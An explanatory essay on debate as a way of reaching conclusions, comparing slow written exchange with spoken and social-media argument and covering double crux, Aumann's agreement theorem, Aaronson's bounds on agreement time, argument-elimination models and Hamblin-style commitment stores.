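# Debate as a method for reaching conclusions: written exchange over several days compared with spoken and social-media argument

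## What a debate is and what it can settle

A debate is an exchange in which two or more parties defend incompatible answers to one question and reply to each other. Parliaments, student societies, academic journals and families all hold debates. The people who defend the answers are the debaters, and one turn by each side makes a round. Some debates have a judge, who decides which answer the debate supports. Some have a moderator, who runs the exchange and enforces its rules without deciding the question. A television host who stops a speaker for running over time is moderating, and would also be judging if she announced a winner. The audience is whoever listens or reads without taking a turn, and many debates have none.

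In *Let's Have More Actual Debates*, the communication scholars Eckstein and Keith (2026) use the word "debate" more narrowly, for the tradition of parliamentary, Oxford Union and intercollegiate debating. Such a debate has a specific proposition, two sides taking turns with more or less spontaneous answers, ground rules, the idea of winning and losing, and an audience. They distinguish it from dialogue, in which people share perspectives, and from discussion, in which people explore and refine ideas together. They also grant that people call all sorts of long disagreements "debates", including ones that run for decades in print. The wider sense is more useful for comparing settings, because two scientists who argue by letter may reach a conclusion without an audience and perhaps without a winner.

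### Four ways a debate can end

The simplest result of a debate is agreement. For example, two flatmates argue about whether the rent covers heating until one finds the clause in the lease and the other concedes. Agreement is the end point of convergence, in which the debaters' positions move closer together, whether or not they move towards the truth. Elliot Temple, a philosopher who writes about rationality, describes a real case in the comments under his 2026 post *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More*. He was debating a vegan who hated factory farms and thought they were hard to fight because they took care to obey the law. Temple sent him an animal charity's report on violations at such farms, and the man changed his mind.

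A verdict, by contrast, settles what happens next, but the debaters need not accept it as an answer to the question. If a small claims judge orders a landlord to return a tenant's deposit, that settles who gets the money, but the landlord may go home as sure as ever that he was right.

An audience can change its mind even when neither debater does. Two neighbours argue at a residents' meeting about closing a street to cars, and more people raise their hands for the closure at the end than at the start. Some people want debates to aim only at changing the audience's views. A reader of *Better debates* (tsvibt, 2023) suggested a protocol in which neither writer tries to persuade the other. Each side writes up to 10,000 words, the two swap texts at the same moment, and each then takes a day to repair the weak points. They repeat this until neither wants to change anything, and the public gets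 both final texts side by side.

In the remaining case, the debaters still disagree but now know what they disagree about. Suppose two parents disagree about whether their daughter may walk to school, then discover that for both of them it depends on whether anyone supervises the main road crossing at eight in the morning. The parent who would allow it would change their mind if the crossing were unsupervised, and the other parent would change theirs if it were supervised. A claim that would change a debater's conclusion if it proved false is called a crux. When the same point would change both debaters' conclusions, as it does here, it is a double crux.

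The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, built a technique around the idea. Its example is school uniforms. Suppose Anna believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and Ben believes the opposite. They look for a second claim B, for instance that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. B is a double crux if Anna and Ben disagree about B as well, if Anna would give up A on learning that B was false, and if Ben would come round to A on learning that B was true. Anna's half is "if not B, then not A" and Ben's half is "if B, then A". Put together, the two halves make A stand or fall with B. CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled it, because the two now share a belief about how the world works and can go and look at the evidence. (The post *Some things I think about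 Double Crux and related topics* keeps capital letters for the technique and small letters for the shared claim. People can stumble on a double crux without ever having heard of Double Crux.)

It is unclear how often disputes have a structure that permits this. CFAR acknowledges that someone may hold something like eight co-cruxes, any five of which would be enough. A view about income tax may rest on a dozen considerations, and refuting one of them will barely change it. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander said he always turns down grant applications from projects to "solve debate" because he has watched about a dozen fail and thinks real debates almost never correspond to arguments that one could map as premises and conclusions. He was mainly criticizing argument-mapping software, but the search for a crux needs some of the same structure.

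A debate can narrow a disagreement to different degrees. *some thoughts on double crux* ranks the outcomes of presenting an argument to someone who disagrees. The best is that they accept it. The next best is that the two find a precise point on which both their positions depend. A little worse is that they find a precise disagreement that turns out not to settle the whole question. This last outcome is still useful because a third party then knows where to look.

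Sometimes the narrowing shows that the two sides don't disagree. For example, two managers might argue over whether a colleague is reliable, then find that one means punctual and the other means accurate. CFAR says disagreements often disappear like this once people remove the ambiguity, and counts it as success. Strictly speaking, the managers were never debating, since their answers were compatible, though neither could have known that at the start.

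One check against this kind of confusion is the ideological Turing test, which a debater passes by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold it take him for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a post for Econlib (2011), by analogy with Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. The economist Paul Krugman, a liberal, would take the same test among libertarians. Caplan also argued that if people who can explain a position correctly still reject it, the position is less likely to be right. He called this criterion imperfect, and one of his readers pointed out that people with minority views learn the majority's view just by living among the majority. A pass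 may therefore reflect exposure as much as objectivity, but the test does show fairly directly whether a debater understands the position he is attacking.

### Convergence and correctness

None of these results guarantees a true conclusion, and they fall short in different ways.

Agreement at the end of a debate does not show that the conclusion is true, because both sides may have been wrong. If one colleague says that a meeting is on Tuesday and another says Wednesday, they may agree on Wednesday when the meeting is on Thursday. Even where one side must be right, the other may prevail for reasons unconnected with the question, such as tiredness or rank. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which everyone in a debate gains from consensus on true beliefs, but each person loses something by changing his or her own mind.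 Each therefore has an incentive to leave the work of exploring alternatives to the others. This is a model, not a record of actual debates, but if it is roughly right, we would expect the debater who gives way to be, fairly often, the one who minds it least.

Apparent agreement is even weaker evidence. Temple used to post claims such as "sexism is rare" on forums for rational discussion, where a dozen active members might each have thousands of hours of workplace experience. When nobody contradicted him, he concluded that none of them had seen blatant sexism at work. He now thinks that people with contrary evidence often keep it to themselves.

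The quality of a debate's verdict depends on the judge, who may respond to fluency or confidence. Competitive debating trains people to argue whichever side they draw. Eckstein and Keith quote Theodore Roosevelt, who complained in 1913 that intercollegiate contests taught students that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments. An audience has the same weaknesses as a judge and usually less time. A shift in its opinion is also easy to mistake for learning. Eckstein and Keith report surveys of 185 participants, taken before and after first-year college students debated a policy of the city of Tacoma. Mean scores rose from 3.89 to 5.28 for understanding complex policy questions and from 4.24 to 4.72 for comfort in expressing opinions. Openness to diverse perspectives barely changed, from 5.22 to 5.26, although they list it among the gains. They mention no comparison group that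 read about the policy without debating it, and none of the three measures shows whether anyone reached a better judgment about the policy.

A double crux has a subtler flaw. Anna and Ben agree that the case for uniforms depends entirely on whether they blur class distinctions, but they could both be wrong to think so. Uniforms might blur class distinctions and still be a bad idea because they cost poor families too much. By checking B, Anna and Ben find out what they will conclude about A, but they learn whether A is true only if it really does depend on B.

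How often a format produces a conclusion should therefore be measured separately from how often its conclusions are right. Suppose one format ends 80 out of 100 disputes in agreement, and 55% of those agreements are correct. Another ends only 30 in agreement, but 90% of those are correct. The first yields 44 true conclusions and 36 false ones, while the second yields 27 true and 3 false. Someone choosing a restaurant might use the first format, but a hospital choosing a drug dose should use the second and leave the other 70 disputes open. In most everyday debates, nobody has an answer key, so people can't tell how often the conclusions are right. This is one reason to run experiments in which AI systems debate questions with known answers.

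Debates can also widen political differences instead of bridging them. For this reason, the philosopher Ken Boyd objects to treating debate as the best approach to socially divisive issues, though he grants that it teaches people to analyse and formulate arguments.

### Temple's case for slow written debate

After his reversals, Temple still considered debate a good method, but less effective than he had thought. He prefers to debate in writing over several days, on a forum or by letter or email, because people then have time to think over and edit their replies, can respond to exact quotations, and can read the works the other side cites. *Debate Policy*, his standing terms for debating strangers, specifies asynchronous writing, meaning that each side writes on its own schedule, and treats a reply within two days as standard.

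He counts an exchange of roughly five messages from each person in one day as short, and one of roughly fifteen over three days as medium, with some allowance for message length. He says that short exchanges rarely reach a conclusion, and that most exchanges in online comments do not last into a second day.

These are an experienced debater's impressions. Temple does not count debates or compare similar disputes in different formats. It is also hard to infer cause from the pattern, because people who are still writing on the third day are probably more patient than those who left on the first, and care more about the question. Their exchanges might reach conclusions more often even if the extra days had no effect. Easy disputes, meanwhile, end early because someone settles them, as the flatmates with the lease did in two messages.

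Temple was answering a commenter under *I Changed My Mind about Error-Correcting Debate, Misogyny and More* who disliked "debate" as a frame and wanted more people to stand up for "collaborative truth-seeking". The commenter argued that it takes a lot of work before two people share enough context to know that at least one of them is wrong, since both may be right but using words differently. In the commenter's view, people make progress by sharing world models (each person's general picture of how things fit together), aligning terms, finding where the models diverge and looking at evidence, and calling this a debate adds little. The commenter later added that someone who represents a claim has less incentive to point out its flaws. *Collaborative Truth-Seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that people who start out debating easily slip into trying to win.

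Temple replies that debate has a narrower goal. Two people with contradictory beliefs can usually agree that it would be good to know which belief is mistaken. To find out, they need to share only the parts of their world models that bear on the contradiction. They can trace each position back to its premises until they reach a cause of the disagreement, such as evidence that one of them had never seen, and ignore differences that would not change the conclusion. This requires less time and good will than full collaboration. Temple also argues that accepting debates gives critics a chance to correct a public intellectual who might otherwise stay wrong for a whole career by collaborating only with congenial people.

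The commenter seems to have the better argument about the opening stage of a debate. Nobody can tell a contradiction from a confusion over words without doing some of the work the commenter describes, and CFAR's procedure also has people define terms before they look for cruxes. Temple accepts that debaters will need some clarifying questions, so the two differ mainly over how much is enough. Temple's point about good will is stronger than it looks, and his own experience on the forums supports it. The members who kept quiet about sexism had no particular motive to correct him, whereas an opponent would have had one. But while an opponent will produce the evidence against Temple's view, they may withhold the evidence against their own.

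Temple himself adds two qualifications. He thinks unfocused debate often does harm, whereas unfocused collaboration is mildly good, so debate needs either a skilled moderator or a method that the debaters have the discipline to follow. His optimism about reaching conclusions also rests partly on a theory of knowledge he knows is unpopular. He holds that people should judge ideas pass or fail, so one unanswered criticism can be decisive. On the more common view, arguments and evidence raise or lower a person's confidence by degrees, and an honest debate might only move someone from 80% to 65%. Temple concedes that his theory's usefulness for debate is no evidence that it is true. A reader who holds the common view should count that fifteen-point drop as a valid result and expect fewer debates to end conclusively than Temple does.

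### The features on which formats differ

"Writing over several days" bundles together several things that could each make a difference. Six features separate most formats.

| Feature | How formats vary | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Immediate replies, or replies hours or days apart | Whether debaters can think, check a source or calm down before answering |
| Permanence | Speech that fades, or a text that anyone can quote | Whether a debater can misreport the other side, or quietly shift ground |
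| Length | One round, or dozens | Whether the exchange gets past opening statements to the reasons behind them |
| Audience | None, a few colleagues, or a crowd of strangers | Whom the debaters are trying to convince, and how embarrassing it is to concede |
| Moderation | None, a timekeeper, or someone who presses for answers | Whether a debater can dodge a question or change the subject |
| Stakes | Nothing, money, reputation, or a decision that binds people | How hard debaters prepare, and what they lose by admitting an error |

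These features vary more independently than the usual labels suggest. A recorded radio debate is spoken and permanent. A chat between two people at their keyboards is written and nearly immediate. Caplan wanted to raise the stakes of his test by betting money on the outcome, which he could have done in any medium. Like letters, social media posts are written, quotable and often hours apart, so if arguments go worse there than by letter, writing itself cannot be the explanation. Two colleagues who move a quarrel from a public thread to email change the audience, the stakes and probably the length at once, so if the quarrel then goes better, they will not know which change helped.

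## How repeated exchange can produce agreement

Another person's opinion can be evidence as well as something to rebut. If two colleagues have read the same forecast and one is much surer of rain, she may know something the other doesn't, perhaps from looking out of the window. In the 1970s economists began to study what happens when two people treat each other's opinions as evidence. On their assumptions, people who keep exchanging opinions must eventually agree, although they may agree on an answer that a fuller exchange would have corrected.

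### Aumann's theorem

The theory describes beliefs as probabilities. A person starts with a prior, the probability she gives an event before she has any evidence. When she learns something, she rules out the states of the world that do not fit it and recalculates the probability, which gives her posterior. Theorists call people who reason perfectly this way Bayesians.

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, two people who watch a vase fall, and see each other watching, have common knowledge that it fell. People who trust each other make their opinions common knowledge by telling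 them to each other.

In symbols, let p be the shared prior and A the event. Each person's information sorts the possible states into groups, so that she can tell which group holds the true state but not which state within the group it is. Write P₁ for the group that person 1 knows to hold the truth, and P₂ for person 2's group. Their posteriors are:

q₁ = p(A and P₁) / p(P₁)

q₂ = p(A and P₂) / p(P₂)

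The theorem is that if it is common knowledge that q₁ = a and q₂ = b, then a = b.

The proof is short. Let S be the smallest set of states that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the truth. S consists of whole groups of person 1's. Her posterior must be a in every one of them, or it would not be common knowledge that she holds a. Since A has probability a within each group, it has probability a within S. S also consists of whole groups of person 2's, so by the same reasoning A has probability b within S. A can have only one probability within S, so a and b are equal. Aumann called this "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework, and said he published it with some diffidence.

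The theorem requires more than each person knowing the other's probability, as Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. Person 1 can tell whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and person 2 can tell whether it is in {w, x, y} or is z. The event is that the state is w or z, and the true state is w. Person 1 therefore gives the event a probability of 1/2, and person 2 gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability without being told, but the two probabilities differ. Person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's probability, because person 2 cannot rule out y, and in y person 1 would not know whether person 2's probability was 1/3 or 1.

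Stating their estimates aloud brings the two people to agreement, even though each had already worked out what the other would say. Person 2 says "1/3", which makes it common knowledge that the state is not z. If the state were y, person 1 would now know it and would say "0". She says "1/2" instead, so person 2 rules out y and also moves to 1/2.

Besides honesty and trust, the theorem requires each person to know what information the other would have in each possible state of the world. Otherwise, neither could work out what the other's stated probabilities reveal. The theorem also requires a common prior, meaning that both people start with the same probabilities. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's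 view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this was inconclusive, since such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

### Agreement by turns

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a conversation that leads to the end state in Aumann's proof. Two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information take turns announcing their posterior probabilities. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different probability, then recalculates and replies. They always reach agreement after a finite number of turns.

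Suppose a parcel is in one of nine lockers, all equally likely. Alma knows whether it is in the top row (lockers 1 to 3), the middle row (4 to 6) or the bottom row (7 to 9). Bruno knows whether its locker is red (1 to 4), blue (5 to 8) or green (9). Only lockers 3 and 4 are refrigerated, and Alma and Bruno want to estimate the probability that the parcel is in one of them. The parcel is in locker 1, so Alma knows only that it is in the top row, and Bruno knows only that its locker is red.

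| Turn | Announcement | Lockers this rules out | Lockers still possible for someone who hears only the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alma: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Bruno: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Alma: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Bruno: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alma first says 1/3 because one of the three lockers in her row is refrigerated. She would have said the same if the parcel were in the middle row, but 0 if it were in the bottom row, so her answer rules out lockers 7, 8 and 9. Bruno then says 1/2 because two of his four red lockers are refrigerated. If the parcel were in a blue locker, he would have narrowed it down to 5 and 6 by now and said 0, since neither is refrigerated. His answer therefore rules out 5 and 6.

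Alma then says 1/3 again, and Bruno can infer from her unchanged answer that the parcel is not in locker 4. If it had been in the middle row, his answer would have left her with only locker 4, and she would have said 1. Bruno is left with lockers 1, 2 and 3, so he lowers his answer to 1/3.

Repeating a number can therefore give the listener new information, because the speaker has heard something since the last time and might have changed her answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree.

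As students in 1977, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could not believe Aumann's paper, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite series of announced probabilities could be the opening of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians. In one example they constructed, the announcements run 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, so the two seem to agree from the start and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is that when one perfect Bayesian claims certainty, the other must agree at once, because claiming certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

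This makes it hard to judge a debate by whether anyone changes position. If Alma and Bruno had stopped after three turns, an onlooker would have seen one person stuck at 1/3 and the other at 1/2, and would have called it a deadlock. The theory therefore supports Temple's impression that short exchanges rarely reach a conclusion, but only weakly, because two people who had stopped listening to each other would have given the same three numbers.

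### Agreement without knowledge

Alma and Bruno ended at 1/3, the same answer they would have reached if she had named the row and he had named the colour. Exchanging opinions alone may not produce the answer that sharing the evidence would. Suppose two friends each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Whichever side one friend sees, the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, so both say 1/2. They agree immediately, and further rounds would change nothing. Yet if either had said "mine came up heads", the other would have known whether the coins matched.

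In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner start from a version of this case and ask when agreement does imply accuracy, meaning closeness to the estimate that the two would reach by sharing all their information. They measure the value of a piece of information by how much it lowers the expected squared error of an estimate. For someone who has seen neither coin, an estimate of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4. Looking at one coin doesn't lower the error, but then looking at the other cuts it to 0. The two pieces of information are complements, because each is valuable only to someone who already has the other.

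With substitutes, by contrast, each piece of information is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with readings from two thermometers on the same wall. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if this holds at every stage of the conversation, whatever the two people have already revealed, then people who nearly agree are also near the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know. Two diners comparing impressions of the same restaurant probably have substitutes. If one lodger knows that the thief limped and another knows who in the house has a limp, they have complements, and they may keep agreeing that they don't know who did it.

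Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such failures rare. In their analysis, people reach the pooled estimate in a single step with probability 1. For example, if the second friend's coin is slightly bent and lands heads 51% of the time, the first friend will say 0.51 on seeing heads and 0.49 on seeing tails. The second friend can then tell what she saw and work out the answer. But this depends on the friends quoting exact probabilities and knowing how to decode them, and in an ordinary conversation both would say "about fifty-fifty" and stop there.

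A stated probability also does not show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagined two people with a coin of unknown bias, who begin by treating every bias as equally likely. One tosses it once and gets heads, which raises her probability of heads on the next toss to 2/3. The other tosses it once and gets tails, which lowers his to 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they can infer from these numbers that there was one head and one tail, and they settle on 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so people who do not know how many tosses the other made cannot tell how much weight to give the number. Suppose she got a head on her one toss and he got three tails in four. Splitting the difference between their probabilities would still give 1/2, but the right estimate from all five tosses is 3/7.

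Aumann's theorem implies that they would eventually agree by repeatedly announcing revised numbers, but they could also just say what they tossed. In a debate, people share their evidence by giving their reasons. This lets the other side combine facts that mean little separately and see whether a confident opinion rests on one observation or many, so the information people share matters more than the number of rounds.

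### How long agreement takes

A conversation that must end in agreement might still take a thousand years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people go on disagreeing, and then proved his suspicion wrong. In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two Bayesians with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

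1 / (δε²)

messages. To come within a quarter of each other with probability three quarters, they need at most 64. To come within a tenth with probability nine tenths, they need at most 1,000. How much the two people know does not enter into the formula, so two specialists with forty years of reading each have the same limit as two schoolchildren. The result still holds, with a larger constant, if they only say "high", "low" or "medium" compared with what an outsider who had heard the whole conversation would estimate.

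Aaronson's explanation relies on the odd fact that perfect Bayesians cannot predict which way they will disagree next. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice says 90%. If Alice is a perfect Bayesian, she expects Bob to move to 90% on average, whereas a real person might hope to move him only to 15%. Bob's next estimate will combine what her number reveals with everything he knows, so it will be better informed than hers, and she has no reason to expect it to be higher or lower. Their successive estimates therefore behave like a random walk between 0 and 1. While the two remain more than ε apart, the steps are about ε long, so the walk reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps.

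Instead of the walk, the proof tracks the average of the squared estimates, which can only grow. If a message leaves a probability of at least δ that the estimates differ by more than ε, it raises this average by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The bound does not address whether the agreed estimate is true. Aaronson says that whether the estimates match external reality is irrelevant for his purpose, and points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. The two friends with coins also agree on 1/2 before exchanging a message, but without ignoring their evidence.

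It also leaves out the effort of thinking. A perfect Bayesian keeps track of every possible state of the world, and if 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 2^10,000 states. Aaronson devised a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate the conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 when ε and δ are both a quarter. He acknowledges that the procedure is not practical.

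Finally, the bound requires a common prior, and Aaronson ends his paper by rejecting that assumption. He writes that five-year-olds at Sunday school are to some extent acquiring their priors, rather than updating a shared prior over possible religions. People with different priors can disagree even when they share every fact. Suppose one neighbour begins 80% sure that a new bypass will cut traffic in the village and another begins 20% sure. Both then read a report that is four times as likely to appear if the bypass would work as if it would not. The first becomes 94% sure and the second 50%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are still 44 points apart.

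The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take the opposite view, as Aaronson reports. They argue that something, such as a kindergarten teacher, must have made two people's priors differ, and that before then their priors were the same. If the difference goes back to their genes, each should ask why an opinion deserves confidence when other genes would have produced the opposite one. Aaronson replies that a person's priors are part of what makes her who she is, and that understanding another's perspective is different from adopting it. He claims only that there may be more than one rational prior, not that every prior is rational. Even if Cowen and Hanson are right about what people ought to do, Aaronson's account seems closer to what debaters face.

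*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to groups whose members start from different priors. It adds an opening stage in which the members exchange messages until they share a prior, and then applies Aaronson's method. For N members, the number of further messages grows no faster than N⁷/(δε)², so doubling the size of the group multiplies this upper limit by 128. A real group might need far fewer messages, but the limit suggests why agreement could be much harder for a committee than for two people.

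### Arguments that rule positions out

In all these models, people exchange estimates. The philosopher Gregor Betz developed a model in which they exchange arguments instead, and Handfield and colleagues built their model of debate on his framework. A position is a set of answers, true or false, to every claim under debate, so three claims allow eight possible positions. Each argument rules out the positions that contradict it, and a debater whose position is ruled out moves to one that remains, changing as few beliefs as possible.

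Suppose friends are planning a Monday outing and disagree about three claims: the museum is open, its café is open, and it will rain. Someone argues that if the museum is open, the café must be too. This rules out the two positions in which the museum is open and the café is shut, one with rain and one without. Dana believed that the museum was open, the café was shut and it would rain, so she must change her position. She can decide either that the café is open or that the museum is shut. Both options change only one belief, and the argument gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

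If both are in fact open and it rains, Dana started with one false belief and would have two if she decided that the museum was shut. Accepting a sound argument in good faith can therefore leave someone further from the truth for a while. Handfield and colleagues suggest that this makes some reluctance to change one's mind reasonable, because people who learn that their views are inconsistent may not learn which one to drop.

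If every argument is valid, the true position always survives, so debaters who keep eliminating other positions will eventually be left with only the truth. In the model, the most effective strategy is to argue from claims one believes to a conclusion one rejects, which amounts to searching for contradictions in one's own views. When both debaters do this, the pair ends up with more true beliefs than under any other combination of strategies, however long the debate lasts. They also have to change their minds often.

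Handfield and colleagues gave each debater the payoff w × v − d, where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of changes of mind along the way, and w is the weight the debater puts on truth. When w is low, both usually refuse to debate, and their beliefs stay as accurate as coin tosses. Higher values of w generally bring better results, but over a narrow range, debaters who care more about truth end up with fewer true beliefs between them, because each responds to the other's eagerness by arguing less helpfully.

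The results change if debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments. An invalid argument can remove the true position, which never comes back in this model. Further arguments may then lead the debaters away from the truth, so more rounds are not always better. In long debates, the relentless strategy does worse than strategies that can end in stalemate. How much of this applies to actual debates depends on whether people can return to a view they wrongly abandoned.

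### Decisive criticism and gradual updating

Temple thinks they can. In his pass-or-fail view of ideas, based on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, someone may still answer a decisive criticism later. A debater who shares this view looks for a single contradiction and expects the debate to end when somebody finds one. A Bayesian, who judges ideas by degrees, collects considerations on both sides and may be satisfied with narrowing the disagreement.

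Popper's case rests on an asymmetry that Handfield and colleagues retell. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Temple adds that the Bayesian approach runs into the problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying any step from past cases to future ones. He also thinks adding up weighted pros and cons is a flawed way to make decisions.

Choosing the starting probabilities is also a problem for the gradual view. Some theorists have proposed basing them on simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given series of experiences. Aaronson objects that the resulting probabilities would depend partly on the choice of programming language. Debaters can also misuse degrees of belief to avoid conceding. A debater who lowers her confidence by one percentage point after every good objection can keep her position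 through dozens of them. But if she begins at 80% and hears ten independent objections, each twice as likely to arise if she is wrong as if she is right, her confidence should fall below half a percent.

A refutation is only as reliable as the observation behind it, so it may not be decisive. For example, someone who reports a black swan may have seen a cormorant. Many everyday arguments are also defeasible, meaning that a further fact can defeat them. If a shop normally opens on Saturdays, we can conclude that it will open this Saturday, unless we learn that the day is a public holiday. Handfield and colleagues leave such arguments out of their model for simplicity, and note that scientists often rely on accumulating positive evidence that is strong but not conclusive.

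Temple's allowance for later answers deals with part of this. A critic can reopen the claim about swans by questioning whether the bird was a swan. But the debaters must then decide whether that reply is good enough, and it is hard to see how they can do so without asking how likely the witness was to be mistaken. The two views agree about proofs. A Bayesian who receives a proof becomes certain of its conclusion, and so does anyone who trusts her, as Temple would want. The views differ over how many arguments in a typical debate resemble proofs.

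In the Wason selection task, a psychology puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards one must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7. Someone who chose E and 4 can see the mistake when a partner points out that nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, while a vowel on the back of the 7 would. One person who sees this can persuade a whole group. If the members only announced their answers and how sure they were, four people who were confident but wrong might easily outweigh the one who was right.

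### Opinions and reasons in a political chat

Few political questions are like the card puzzle, but reasons may still persuade people more than opinions do. Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2022), in *Using Arguments to Persuade*, tested this during the California ballot of November 2018, when voters decided whether to let local governments expand rent control. In the eight days before the vote, they asked 2,934 people online how they intended to vote. They then put 1,126 of them into 264 anonymous text chats, starting with five people in each, to discuss the measure. The chats averaged about 11 minutes. After the ballot, they asked people how they had voted. They also trained a program to pick out the messages that contained an argument and not just a claim or a greeting.

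The paper reports that 26% of people changed their opinion. This figure covers both people who chatted and people who did not, and almost half of those who changed had been unsure beforehand and then made up their minds. Of the 1,201 people whose answers the researchers could compare, 164 (about 14%) switched sides. Taking part in a chat had no detectable effect on whether someone switched.

Hearing opposing arguments in the chats did seem to matter. Among people who met at least one partner arguing against their position, 17.8% switched, compared with 8.9% of the rest. The number of partners who merely held the opposite opinion made no detectable difference. Each partner who already agreed with the participant lowered the odds of switching by about a third, whether or not that partner gave any arguments. Hüning and colleagues read this as a double standard, in which people accept bare agreement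 from their own side but want reasons from the other.

A Bayesian would also count an opponent's bare opinion as evidence, so these voters were not behaving as Aumann's theorem assumes. They may have had good reason to give weight only to arguments, which they could assess for themselves. They were dealing with strangers for eleven minutes and could not tell whether an opinion rested on years of renting or on a single advertisement.

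The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but did not control what anyone typed, so participants who were already wavering may have drawn more arguments out of their partners. About a third of those who chatted did not return for the second survey, although the results were much the same after a statistical correction for these dropouts. Participants also reported their own votes.

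The experiment cannot show whether anyone moved towards a better answer, because nobody knows the correct answer on rent control. Opponents of the measure used more arguments than its supporters, and the effect of arguments appeared only among people who had planned to vote for the measure. If the supporters had the stronger case but presented less of it, the arguments in those chats moved votes in the wrong direction.

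## What committing to a position does

A debater usually takes a committed position, a claim that she has put on record and must defend, revise openly or withdraw. People expect more consistency from her than from a perfect Bayesian, who can give a claim a probability of 1/3 and later 1/2 without owing anyone an explanation. Commitment makes it harder for the debater to dodge criticism, but it also gives her a motive not to notice that she is wrong.

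### Keeping a record of claims

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin set out rules for a conversation in which each person has a commitment store, a running list of the statements they have made or accepted. As Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, each move adds statements to a store or removes them. A speaker can assert something, withdraw it, ask the other person for a reason, or ask the other person to resolve a contradiction. A speaker who is asked "why?" about a claim she has made must support it or withdraw it. Commitment in this sense differs from belief, because a speaker has to answer for what she said even if she privately doubts it.

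Suppose Marta tells Jon that the village library should close because hardly anyone uses it. Jon asks how she knows, and she says it is always empty on Saturdays. Later she argues that readers would be better off at the library in town because the village library has such long queues on Saturdays. Her commitment store now contains both "the library is empty on Saturdays" and "the library has long queues on Saturdays". Jon reads the two statements back and asks her to resolve them. Under Hamblin's rules she must withdraw one, and she loses the argument that relied on it. If she withdraws the first, Jon can ask again why she thinks hardly anyone uses the library, and she will need a new reason. In an ordinary conversation, Jon might never have noticed the contradiction if the two remarks came twenty minutes apart.

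In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Erik Krabbe worked out what should follow a withdrawal. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises and extends their work. A debater who withdraws one premise of an argument also loses the premises that worked together with it and any reasons she gave for it, so her opponent can't attack the remains of an argument she has already dropped. She keeps the conclusion until her opponent challenges it again, and she doesn't have to justify giving in.

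They also separate assertions, which a debater must defend on request, from concessions, which she only allows the other side to use. If Marta agrees to assume that the bus to town costs £3, Jon can build an argument on that figure, but he can't demand that she prove it.

Deciding how freely people may change their minds in a debate is difficult. In one of Krabbe's examples, someone agrees that a witness is trustworthy, waits for his opponent to draw a conclusion from it, and then says that perhaps the witness is not trustworthy after all. Nobody can build a case against an opponent who does this repeatedly. But never withdrawing anything is also unreasonable, and a dispute can only end in agreement if somebody gives up a claim or a doubt. Walton and Krabbe suggest a fairly permissive discussion with stricter passages inside it, in which withdrawing a claim always carries a small penalty.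 A permissive discussion can also reveal assumptions that people did not know they held. Walton regards this as one of the discussion's functions, while the philosopher Gábor Forrai considers it a welcome side effect.

Pragma-dialectics, a code of conduct for critical discussion by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, includes a rule for ending disputes. A debater who fails to defend her standpoint must retract it, and if she succeeds, her opponent must retract his doubt. The rule builds on the duty to defend a claim when asked. Most philosophers accept this duty, though Walton notes that some make exceptions for statements such as "I have ten fingers".

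A failed defence shows only that the debater could not support the claim on this occasion, and the claim may still be true. Marta may be right about the library but bad at arguing, or the best evidence may be in a council report that neither debater has read.

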